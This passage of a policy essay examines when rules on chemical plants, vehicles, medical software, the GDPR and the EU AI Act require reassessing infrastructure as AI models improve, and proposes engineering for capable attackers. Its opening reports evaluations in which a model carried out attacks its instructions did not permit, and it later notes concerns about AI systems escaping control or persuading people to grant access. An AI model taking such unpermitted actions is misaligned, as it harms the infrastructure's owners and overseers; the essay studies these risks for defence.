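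The rate rose instead for OpenAI's models, from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 32% with GPT-6 Astra. This increase is also hard to interpret, because Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might be more careful on the real internet. AISI still counts the attacks as failures because Astra's instructions did not permit them even inside the simulation. In July, Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

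GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for largely different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was out of scope or harmful. If that reflects how it really behaves, it should still hold back when an attack becomes easier. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. A more capable successor with the same inclinations could overcome those obstacles, so an owner would need to reconsider its access before upgrading.

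## Rules that require a new assessment after a change

AISI reconsidered its agents' internet access only after some of them had misused it. The law, by contrast, requires operators of chemical plants and makers of cars and medical devices to assess certain changes in advance. How far such duties help with the risks described so far depends on whether replacing the model inside an installation triggers a new assessment, and whether the arrival of better models outside it does too.

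### Chemical plants and "replacement in kind"

The US federal safety rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119, eCFR) applies to employers who handle large quantities of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals. It requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and working methods. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train workers whose jobs the change affects before the process restarts.

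The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A plant can swap a worn pump for another with the specified flow, pressure rating and materials without a review, but it needs a review if the new pump has a seal made of a material outside the specification.

Suppose a private water company stores enough chlorine for the rule to apply, and a language model reads its sensors and recommends doses to the operators. The supplier then installs a newer model that reads the same data and sends recommendations in the same format. If the design specification describes only the interface and a minimum accuracy, the new model satisfies it, and the company can treat the swap as a replacement in kind. Specifications often set minimum performance, which a better model meets more easily, so the exemption can cover even a very large gain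 in ability.

A good argument against reading the exemption this way is that engineers can list nearly all the properties of a pump that matter for safety, but nobody can do this for a language model. Two models with the same interface may recommend different doses from the same readings, and the plant's safety analysis may have relied on how the old model behaved. An appendix to the rule also lists "computer program revisions" among the equipment changes that need managing. But the appendix is not mandatory, and it repeats the exemption for replacements in kind, so it doesn't settle whether a new model counts as one.

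The company can settle it by writing a stricter specification that names the model version, the tools the model may use and the highest dose it may recommend. Any other version fails the specification and needs a review. The specification also records an assumption about the model's capability for later reviewers to find. Releasing new models often would require frequent reviews, though the appendix suggests that a checklist may be enough when the effect of a change is minor and well understood.

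The parallel rule for preventing chemical accidents, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2024), contains the same exemption, so a company that avoids a review under one rule will probably avoid it under the other. The workplace rule also does not cover remote sites that employees visit only periodically, and owners have a strong reason to connect such sites to a network.

When only an attacker's model has improved, nothing at the plant has changed, so the employer has no change to manage. The employer must still update its hazard analysis at least every five years to keep it "consistent with the current process", which doesn't include an attacker's software. The analysis must cover what happens if safety controls fail, so a careful team could include tampering, but attackers aren't on the list of topics it must address. Five years is also a long time between updates. In a third of that time, models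 went from barely starting the attack on AISI's corporate range to completing it.

### Cars that gain functions after sale

In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, a car maker needs official approval for each type of vehicle it sells. Software updates complicate this because they change the car after approval. In a presentation for the car maker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) explained that manufacturers wanted to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already on the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which took effect in January 2021, is meant to keep a vehicle's software in line with its approval throughout the vehicle's life.

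Suppose a car has a front camera and an electric steering motor, but its software only warns the driver when the car drifts out of its lane. Two years after the sale, the maker sends an update that lets the car steer itself back. The update uses hardware the car already had, so this is a capability overhang. According to the software company itemis, the maker has to assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension. Steering is one of the functions that need approval, so this update would probably require an extension. The maker has the same duty if a garage installs the update by cable.

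The chemical-plant rule lets an employer skip the review if the replacement meets the specification, but a car maker must assess an update before concluding that it needs no further approval. The maker must also keep track of its approvals. An identification number links each relevant approval to particular software versions, and a working paper on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* page discusses how to assign these numbers when makers update registered vehicles. By contrast, AI suppliers often offer one model name that always points to the newest version.

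But the assessment covers only the functions that need approval. An update that lets a voice assistant search cabin camera recordings may greatly affect privacy without affecting any approval. If the assistant's model runs on the maker's servers, replacing it changes no software in the car and so may not count as a vehicle update.

Unlike Regulation 156, its companion, Regulation 155, requires car makers to account for better attack tools. To get approval, a maker must have a cybersecurity management system that includes watching for new threats and checking whether existing protections still work against them. A much better hacking model is a new threat, even if the car's software hasn't changed. Car makers are well placed to do this because they employ security staff and can send the same repair to every affected car.

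### Medical software with changes approved in advance

A company that sells medical software in the United States must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Doing this for each improvement to an AI model would be slow. A law passed in December 2022 allows the company to ask the FDA instead to approve planned changes together with the original product.

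The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan in which a company lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that examines skin lesions might plan to retrain its model on more photographs, test it on a separate set and release it only if it still detects at least 92% of cancers. If the FDA authorises the plan and the new model passes, the company can release it without another submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report that the current guidance, issued in August 2025, keeps this arrangement for changes that a company makes exactly as planned.

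The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use. A plan to install whatever general-purpose model a supplier releases next could hardly meet this standard, because nobody can describe the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet. A company might get approval to move to a named successor after certain tests, but it would then have to avoid cloud services that switch customers to a new model automatically, since the switch could come before the tests. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal.

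The FDA also has a safeguard against gradual decline. Many companies get clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the company must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, without any later changes made under the plan. If ten updates each made a device 1% less accurate than the version before, each update would look harmless, but the final version would be almost 10% less accurate than the original. An owner of company files could apply the same idea by comparing each new model with the one in use when the owner set the permissions.

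A change plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes, so better attack tools don't trigger it. A separate US law requires makers of internet-connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. It applies only to devices submitted to the FDA since March 2023, so it leaves out many older machines in hospitals.

### Personal data and a change of risk

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to covering both questions with one rule. Before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Article 35(11) requires a review, where necessary, at least when there is "a change of the risk represented by processing operations", whatever the cause of the change.

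The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a standard form for these assessments in March 2026. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists a change in risk as one reason to assess existing high-risk processing. It has one box for "Data processing has changed" and another for a change in the organisational or societal context. A European town that added AI search to its traffic cameras would tick the first box.

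A hospital may have kept the same partly anonymised patient interviews since 2020 and changed nothing, but an AI agent can now identify some people from ordinary writing for a few dollars each. This gives the hospital a reason to consider whether the "societal context" has changed. That is debatable, but it is easier to argue that the risk has changed, which is the test in Article 35(11) of the GDPR.

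In an explanatory document, the EDPB tells organisations to record the important assets they use to process data, such as "APIs and models" (an API is an interface through which programs exchange requests). It also tells them to consider risks that remain when everything works as designed, such as linking records or identifying people. This advice applies to the office assistant that reveals a confidential reorganisation plan, a problem that a search for faults or break-ins would miss.

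One weakness of the rule is that the organisation decides for itself whether a review is necessary, and nobody notifies it when a stranger gets a better model. The wording is also awkward, because under a literal reading the review checks whether the organisation still processes data as its assessment describes, and the hospital could truthfully answer that it does. The EDPB's form supports a broader reading, but regulators have not made the form compulsory. Matheson, a law firm, notes that the public consultation ran until 9 June 2026 and that a proposed EU law could make a common template mandatory.

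The hospital may not have needed an assessment at first if the interviews were anonymous, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Data counts as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people in it, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. A file that was anonymous in 2020 could therefore become personal data without anyone editing it, and the hospital would then have duties it didn't have before.

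### Models and systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can do many kinds of work. A system is a product that uses a model, such as a program for ranking job applicants. The Act's strictest requirements for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these include systems in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and several other areas. A provider must assess whether a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it.

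Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on the market or into service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Someone other than the original provider who makes such a change can take on the provider's duties. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, so can someone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

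CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor later replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what the vendor anticipated in the first assessment. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A vendor might therefore write that it will update the model from time to time, then claim that it foresaw every later replacement. If EU regulators adopted a requirement like the FDA's that changes be specific and testable, they would close this loophole.

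CERRE also describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, as its provider had planned. But the second system was designed for the old pattern of estimates, and its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification, so the combined risk could increase without a new assessment of either system.

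General-purpose assistants fit the definition even less well, because they usually have no initial assessment for a specific purpose. If Microsoft replaces the model in Copilot, there is no approved version to compare the new one with. If a company's personnel staff use such an assistant to summarise CVs, it isn't clear whether they have given it a high-risk purpose. This is even harder to judge if the supplier adds planning and tool use, and the assistant then starts ranking candidates though nobody decided that it should. CERRE considers the Act poorly suited to this case.

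CERRE, a think tank, warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. Its series on the subject received support or input from Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which would benefit from a higher threshold, but the concern is reasonable. A school whose teachers draft exam questions with an AI assistant could hardly carry out a conformity assessment. In June 2026 the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

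Most of these rules do not apply yet. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems classed by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. At Copilot's pace of one new model every 60 days, a system in the first group could change models about eight times during the delay. Systems already in service when the duties begin will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Owners of older systems will therefore have a reason to argue that a new model is a minor change.

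### What the Act requires of model developers

The duties on general-purpose models started earlier, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They fall on the model's provider, usually the company that developed it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at a third of the original training compute, so for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, it is 10²⁵. A utility that connects the same model to its pump controllers does no training, so it doesn't become a model provider, however much the connection adds to what the model can affect.

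The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, covers such connections more directly. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to update a model's risk report when they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. One example in the code is a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into other systems.

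This makes infrastructure part of a model's assessment, but the developer has a limited view of it. A developer may notice that thousands of customers have started giving its model access to email and payments, but it is much less likely to know that one town has connected the model to a controller from the 1990s. If the town runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer may not know that the town uses it at all.

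### When only the attackers' tools have improved

Rules triggered by an owner's own changes don't cover cases like the intrusion at Monterrey, where only the attacker's tools had improved. If the gateway had been in a plant under the US chemical rule, the employer would have had no change to review. The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems wouldn't have applied to the gateway either, because it contained no AI. If the plant had used a high-risk AI system, the system's provider would have had to review its risks regularly, including the risk of attacks on it, but the review needn't have covered the rest of the plant.

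Rules with a fixed timetable fill part of this gap. US water systems that serve more than 3,300 people have to assess the risk of deliberate attacks, including attacks on their computers, and review the assessment every five years. If a model that is much better at hacking appears at a random point between reviews, the next review is two and a half years away on average. With yearly reviews, the average wait would be six months, which is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the best models.

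Article 35(11) of the GDPR and UN Regulation 155 deal better with the risks from improved AI models because they can require a new assessment without a set date or a change by the owner. But Article 35(11) protects only personal data, and Regulation 155 covers only vehicles. IEC 62443 helps the owner of an industrial plant only if the owner reconsiders which attackers to expect. An owner with no legal duty to reassess can still treat a public warning, such as the one in August 2026 about Siemens controllers, as a reason to do it.

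The table sets each rule against the two questions.

| Rule | Does a new model inside the installation trigger an assessment? | Do better models outside it? |
|---|---|---|
| US chemical-plant rule (29 CFR 1910.119) | Yes, unless the model is a "replacement in kind" | No, and the five-yearly update needn't consider attackers |
| UN Regulation 156 (vehicle updates) | Yes, if the model is part of the vehicle's software | No, but Regulation 155 requires makers to respond to new threats |
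| FDA change control plans | Planned changes need the agreed tests; other significant changes probably need a new submission | No, but makers of newer connected devices must monitor security flaws |
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | Yes, if it changes the risk of high-risk processing | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes, if it is a "substantial modification" | Partly, through regular risk reviews of the AI system |
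| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The model's developer may have to update its risk report | No duty for the equipment's owner |
| US water-system risk assessments | Only at the next five-yearly review | Only at the next five-yearly review |

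## Whether infrastructure should be assessed separately from the model

Few rules oblige an owner to act when a stranger gets a better model. An owner could close this gap by assessing the installation separately, before any particular model reaches it. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Risk depends on the model and the infrastructure together.
2. Models change faster than infrastructure.
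3. Owners do not control which models will meet their installations.
4. Owners should therefore test installations against models that do not exist yet.

Some researchers would rather act on the few companies that develop frontier models. Others would assess each model together with the infrastructure around it, and a third group would start with the infrastructure.

### Whether risk depends on both

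In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish three kinds of AI capabilities. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do in any surroundings. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances for itself. In their example, a model can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, where it could find a calculator, so addition is a reachable capability.

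Suppose an agent on a utility's office network knows how to reprogram a pump controller but lacks the password to the gateway. Reprogramming the controller is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. If the agent can search a shared folder that contains the password, reprogramming the controller is also a reachable capability. The utility can make it unreachable by moving the password somewhere the agent can't access, without changing the model.

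Sharkey and colleagues want an audit whenever somebody proposes to expand a system's affordances and whenever training substantially increases its abilities. This rule would work well for a company that connects an assistant to its payment system. It would not have helped in Monterrey, because nobody there proposed connecting Claude to the water utility.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse must mostly be outside the model. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses are better defences.

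They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, where the output is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first included intimate images made without consent, then withdrew the example because a model can't determine who has consented. A developer can still block all intimate images, since this hinders legitimate users fairly little. Blocking scans of computer networks would hinder them much more, because defenders scan their own networks all the time.

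A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket claims that safety is or isn't a model property, and says that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. This is a modest correction, since Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for work on models. They want testers to build the strongest attacks they can and warn defenders what to expect. In 2024 they considered the added risk from open models that find software flaws to be low, a judgement that shows why such warnings need updating.

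*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. In the simplest case, expected yearly damage is the product of the four. If 50 attackers each make four attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $1 million a year. A better model that doubles the first three factors raises it to $8 million. If the infrastructure's owner then installs a safeguard that limits the damage to $50,000 per success, the expected damage falls to $800,000 a year, less than before the model improved.

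Real estimates are much less certain. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and found that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven. But human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, and language models simulating experts estimated the rest. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their results support the premise that risk depends on both model and target, but a utility can't use them to decide how much to spend.

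### Capability gained outside the model

A model can also become more capable after its release without any change to the model. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains". They describe three that already matter (inference, systems and asset gain) and three that may matter more later.

| Gain | Where the extra ability comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
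| Inference | More computing power while the model works | A small Qwen model matched larger reasoning models by using a new technique |
| Systems | Tools, instructions and software that coordinates several models | Google's Big Sleep found a previously unknown software flaw with a code browser and a debugger |
| Asset | Restricted data, expertise or hardware that the developer and testers lacked | A model working with a government's list of undisclosed software flaws |
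| Embodiment | Sensors and actuators, which are devices that move or switch things | A language model controlling a robot |
| Continual learning | Learning that continues during use | A model that adapts to each user, and might lose some of its safety training |
| Diffusion | Many AI systems in use at once | Failures that spread from one trading agent to another |

Asset gain is the most relevant to infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues mostly give examples involving governments, such as expertise in nuclear physics or data on dangerous pathogens, but their definition also fits a utility's drawings and control programs. The model's developer doesn't have these assets, so it can't test for the gain before release.

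Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They also say that the effect of restricted assets is very hard to estimate because the assets are secret. The thousandfold figure comes from one data set, so it is weak evidence of how much a model would gain from a particular plant's files.

The classification counts sensors and actuators towards asset gain if they are special hardware that the testers lacked, and also towards embodiment gain because they let a model act physically. Testing the model alone would find the same error whether the model recommends the wrong pressure on a screen, where an engineer may notice it, or sends that number straight to a pump, where it may burst a pipe.

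These gains weaken what Goemans and colleagues call model-level governance, which relies on a developer finding and limiting a model's dangerous abilities, mostly before release. The researchers would still keep it. They consider the objection that the best-known gains from systems built around models, including Big Sleep's, relied on models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model still limits what anyone can build around it. They accept that such limits exist, but answer that more people can achieve dangerous results as the abilities available to everyone improve. Model-level measures therefore remain useful, although each further effort may achieve less.

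Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved from model developers to others. But the paper also proposes more duties for developers, including reassessing released models when people discover new ways to strengthen them.

Beyond measures for the model itself, the paper considers duties for companies that build AI systems, limits and identification for agents, and monitoring by cloud providers. It acknowledges that cloud monitoring faces serious legal and technical obstacles. None of these measures requires infrastructure owners to inspect their own equipment, such as the pumps in a pumping station. The closest is "societal resilience", which includes screening orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder to produce a pathogen using a model's advice.

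### Whether models change faster than infrastructure

Owners of dangerous equipment often adopt new AI slowly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution can be sensible. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

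The essay gives good reason to doubt that operators will quickly put new models in control of water plants. Its argument doesn't apply to outside attackers, who can use a new model on a plant whose owner has never adopted AI. Attackers need some time to change their methods too, but the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 took only a few months. Office assistants such as Copilot also switch to new models quickly.

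Some infrastructure can be changed quickly. Someone can turn an old controller's switch to "run" in seconds, and an administrator can remove a permission in minutes. An assessment should compare how long each repair takes with how soon a dangerous model arrives.

### Acting on the developers

The strongest argument for acting on developers is that there are few of them. Perhaps a dozen companies build the most capable models, while the United States alone has 152,000 public water systems. If one developer makes its model refuse to attack pump controllers, every utility gets some protection the same day, including utilities that have never heard of the model.

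The advantage shrinks as others catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains that better chips and methods make it cheaper to train a model to a given standard. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders build even better models, so they usually discover a dangerous ability first and smaller groups acquire it later.

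This supports acting on both developers and infrastructure. Pilz and colleagues want large developers to test their models and share what they learn, and governments to prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available. For simplicity, they assume that people use only models they have trained themselves. Open-weight models spread these abilities faster than that assumption implies, because a small group can download one without paying for training.

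*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. The paper recommends work to reduce the harm from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent. For example, a safety valve on a pump limits the damage no matter how many people have the model.

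Comparisons with nuclear weapons show how hard it is to control the spread of AI models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear non-proliferation has needed an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was partly enforceable because a weapon requires enriched uranium, whereas people can copy an open-weight model as quickly as they can download it.

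Developers' written commitments are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks outside categories chosen in advance, such as hacking and biological weapons. An agent that links old interviews to names might not fit any of these categories.

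These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company may do more or less than its policy promises, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that 82% of its safeguards are missing. But a utility that relies entirely on developers depends on promises it can't enforce.

Owners do choose some of the models that interact with their infrastructure. An employer can restrict an agent to approved models, and a hospital can test a new model before connecting it to patient records. In such cases, testing the model and infrastructure together is more informative than imagining a future model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require reassessment after material changes in performance. That recommendation would suit other buyers too.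 Without such a rule, even a capable organisation can let an assessment lapse, as AISI did with its agents' internet access.

When outsiders use infrastructure, its owners don't control the model, so the case for assessing infrastructure separately is strongest for equipment and data that outsiders can reach.

### Starting with affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues start with an AI system's surroundings because researchers don't agree on which abilities would let a system escape human control, what skills make up those abilities, or how much of each would be dangerous. Companies' thresholds differ too. Anthropic has used the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, while Google DeepMind has used how far a model speeds up AI development. An infrastructure owner can decide now whether an agent needs access to a valve, without waiting for an agreement that may take years.

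Stix and colleagues begin with the deployment context, which combines where a system works with what it does there. A model that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that selects targets for the same army. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and leave people little time to stop it spreading. They would rule out a few uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. For the rest, they would remove unnecessary affordances and restrict permissions to what the task requires, then reassess at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

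Restricting remote access to infrastructure creates more work for staff. Suppose a utility disconnects 30 pumping stations from the internet, and technicians must make two extra visits a month to each one. At an hour and a half per visit, this takes 90 hours a month, more than half of one person's working time. The utility could keep most of the benefit of the connection by blocking remote commands but still letting technicians read measurements remotely. They would then have to visit only to change something.

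Stix and colleagues expect owners to relax restrictions as better models make broad access more profitable. They worry that future systems may persuade people to grant more access or may get around the restrictions. They therefore see their approach as a way to reduce risk now and in the near future. The approach also does little against an intruder who brings their own model.

### Engineering for an attacker who gets in

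It is hard to test infrastructure against a model that doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows what the model will be able to do. If testers imagine an attacker with no limits, every installation fails. One answer is to specify the attacker's resources. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. An infrastructure owner could likewise ask what a gang could do with $10,000, a week and the best open-weight model.

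Assigning a probability to each attack is hard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that classical risk assessment suits language models poorly because it assumes that people can identify most kinds of failure in advance. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, avoid estimating these probabilities. In their method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, they assume that the attack on the computers succeeds and assess how much damage it could do.

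Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, set out what a team should assume at the start. The attacker already has physical and electronic access, including every password. The attacker also understands the equipment and has the necessary tools and engineering skill. The team then works through four phases:

1. It decides what would count as a catastrophe, such as an outage that costs more than $1 million to repair, and ranks the events that could cause one.
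2. It maps the systems behind the worst events and looks for anything that people trust without checking.
3. It works out where an attacker would have to act and what information they would need.
4. It changes the equipment or the process so that an attack through computers can't cause the event. If that is impossible, it uses what it learned in the third phase to detect an attack.

To rank the events, the team scores each one 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several criteria. The table applies the laboratory's example criteria to an imaginary water utility, with made-up scores.

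| Event | Area | Duration | Devices affected | Safety | Doubt about the system afterwards | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tank overflows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Attacker locks every pump controller | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Too much chlorine enters the supply | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

With equal weights, locked controllers rank above a chlorine overdose, although the overdose is more likely to hurt people. If safety counts three times as much as the other criteria, the overdose comes first, with 28 points to 22. The method doesn't require forecasting AI models, but it still requires judging which harms matter most.

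Suppose the utility treats 10 million litres of water a day and the highest safe dose is 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. If the chlorine pump can physically deliver no more than 40 kilograms a day, no command can raise the average dose above that limit. But an attacker could stop the water and leave the chlorine running, which would raise the concentration in the pipe, so the engineers would also need a switch, independent of the controller, that cuts power to the chlorine pump when the flow drops. The protection would then be the same whether the attacker was an unskilled person or a future AI model.

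In *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, an article published by the laboratory, Oberhaus (2025) says the laboratory's researchers turned to physical backstops after concluding that nobody could patch every flaw. They first tried the method with Florida Power and Light, and the trial changed how the company ran its digital systems. More recently, they examined thousands of miles of gas pipeline to see how an attacker could cut off power stations, and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. These accounts come from the laboratory itself and don't show how many attacks the changes have prevented.

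Some of this duplicates ordinary security work. A utility can learn that it should change its factory passwords without a four-phase study. Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) distinguishes its method from a traditional cybersecurity assessment because it produces engineering solutions, "not just cyber controls". The method assumes that the attacker has the chlorine controller's password, while an ordinary assessment might only confirm that the password is strong.

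The number of installations is a more serious problem. Oberhaus reports more than 35 comprehensive engagements and over $40 million in federal funding since 2018. At about five engagements a year, covering the country's public water systems alone would take 30,000 years. The laboratory also trains owners to use the method and has licensed it to 11 companies, but a small town may have nobody to send for training.

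Similar installations could share an assessment. Freeman and colleagues warn that a widely used device is an attractive target because an attacker can repeat one attack in many places. Defenders can also reuse a repair. If 5,000 small utilities use the same controller, modem and chlorine pump, one team could study that combination and publish a checklist for all of them. Each utility would still have to check that its equipment matched.

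Deleting stored data is the closest match to a physical limit such as a smaller chlorine pump. But deletion may destroy data that doctors or historians need, whereas a smaller pump has little downside for the utility in normal operation.

### Warning time and repair time

Engineers can't prevent every bad outcome at once, so an owner needs to know which repairs to start early. To find out, the owner can estimate the lowest model capability at which the installation becomes unacceptably risky, then compare the time they expect to have before models reach it with the time a repair takes.

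Testers can't run a future model, but they can imitate one by helping a current model attack a copy of the installation. They might give it a password, correct its plan or complete a step for it. The least help it needs to produce an unacceptable result is a rough measure of how far away the danger is. If the best current model succeeds after one hint, the next may need none, but the danger is probably further away if it needs stolen drawings, a valid login and an engineer to correct every command.

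Suppose this test shows that a pumping network becomes unsafe once a model can complete a certain 20-hour attack by itself. A closed frontier model then reaches that level, but its developer's safeguards prevent criminals from using it. Going by AISI's July 2026 estimate, an open-weight model will reach the same level four to seven months later, and that gap is the warning time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls such a period an "adaptation buffer", which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and wide access to it. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that using these buffers well is more realistic than trying to stop the ability from spreading.

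If replacing the controllers takes 24 months and work starts on the first day of the 4-to-7-month warning, the network is exposed for 17 to 20 months. The repair times in the table are illustrative.

| Repair | Time needed | Exposure after a warning of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the controllers' switches to "run" | 1 week | None |
| Add a second proof of identity to remote access | 3 months | None |
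| Replace the modems at every site | 10 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Replace the controllers | 24 months | 17 to 20 months |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Attackers wait for an open-weight model. The Monterrey attacker used commercial models, and if others can do the same, there is no warning and the exposure lasts all 24 months.
- Open-weight models catch up on this particular attack as quickly as they have on AISI's tests.
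- The owner notices the frontier model at once and has the money ready. If approval takes six months, the exposure grows to between 23 and 26 months.
- The test found the true threshold. Better software around an existing model could cross it earlier.
- The refit protects nothing until it is finished.

Owners have the most control over the last of these. If the network has 24 stations and engineers finish one a month, the average station is exposed for only about six to nine months. The utility can reduce the risk further by starting with the stations where an attack would do the most harm.

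An exposed utility won't necessarily be attacked. If it has a 5% chance of a successful attack each year, the chance over 17 to 20 months is about 7% to 8%. A utility might accept that risk for a tank that could overflow into a field, but not for a chlorine pump without a physical limit.

To avoid any exposure, the utility would have to start replacing its controllers 17 to 20 months before a frontier model could complete the attack. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, the best models at that point could only handle tasks of about one hour to an hour and 40 minutes, a nineteenth to a twelfth of the length of the attack. Few boards would approve a two-year refit while models were still that limited.

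An owner could make that decision easier by writing the threshold into the installation's approval, for example "acceptable while no model can complete a 20-hour attack unaided". Jackson and colleagues list keeping track of a risk assessment's assumptions among the field's open problems. For a single pumping network, the owner could start by having a named person check that condition against published test results every few months and giving them the authority to begin the refit.
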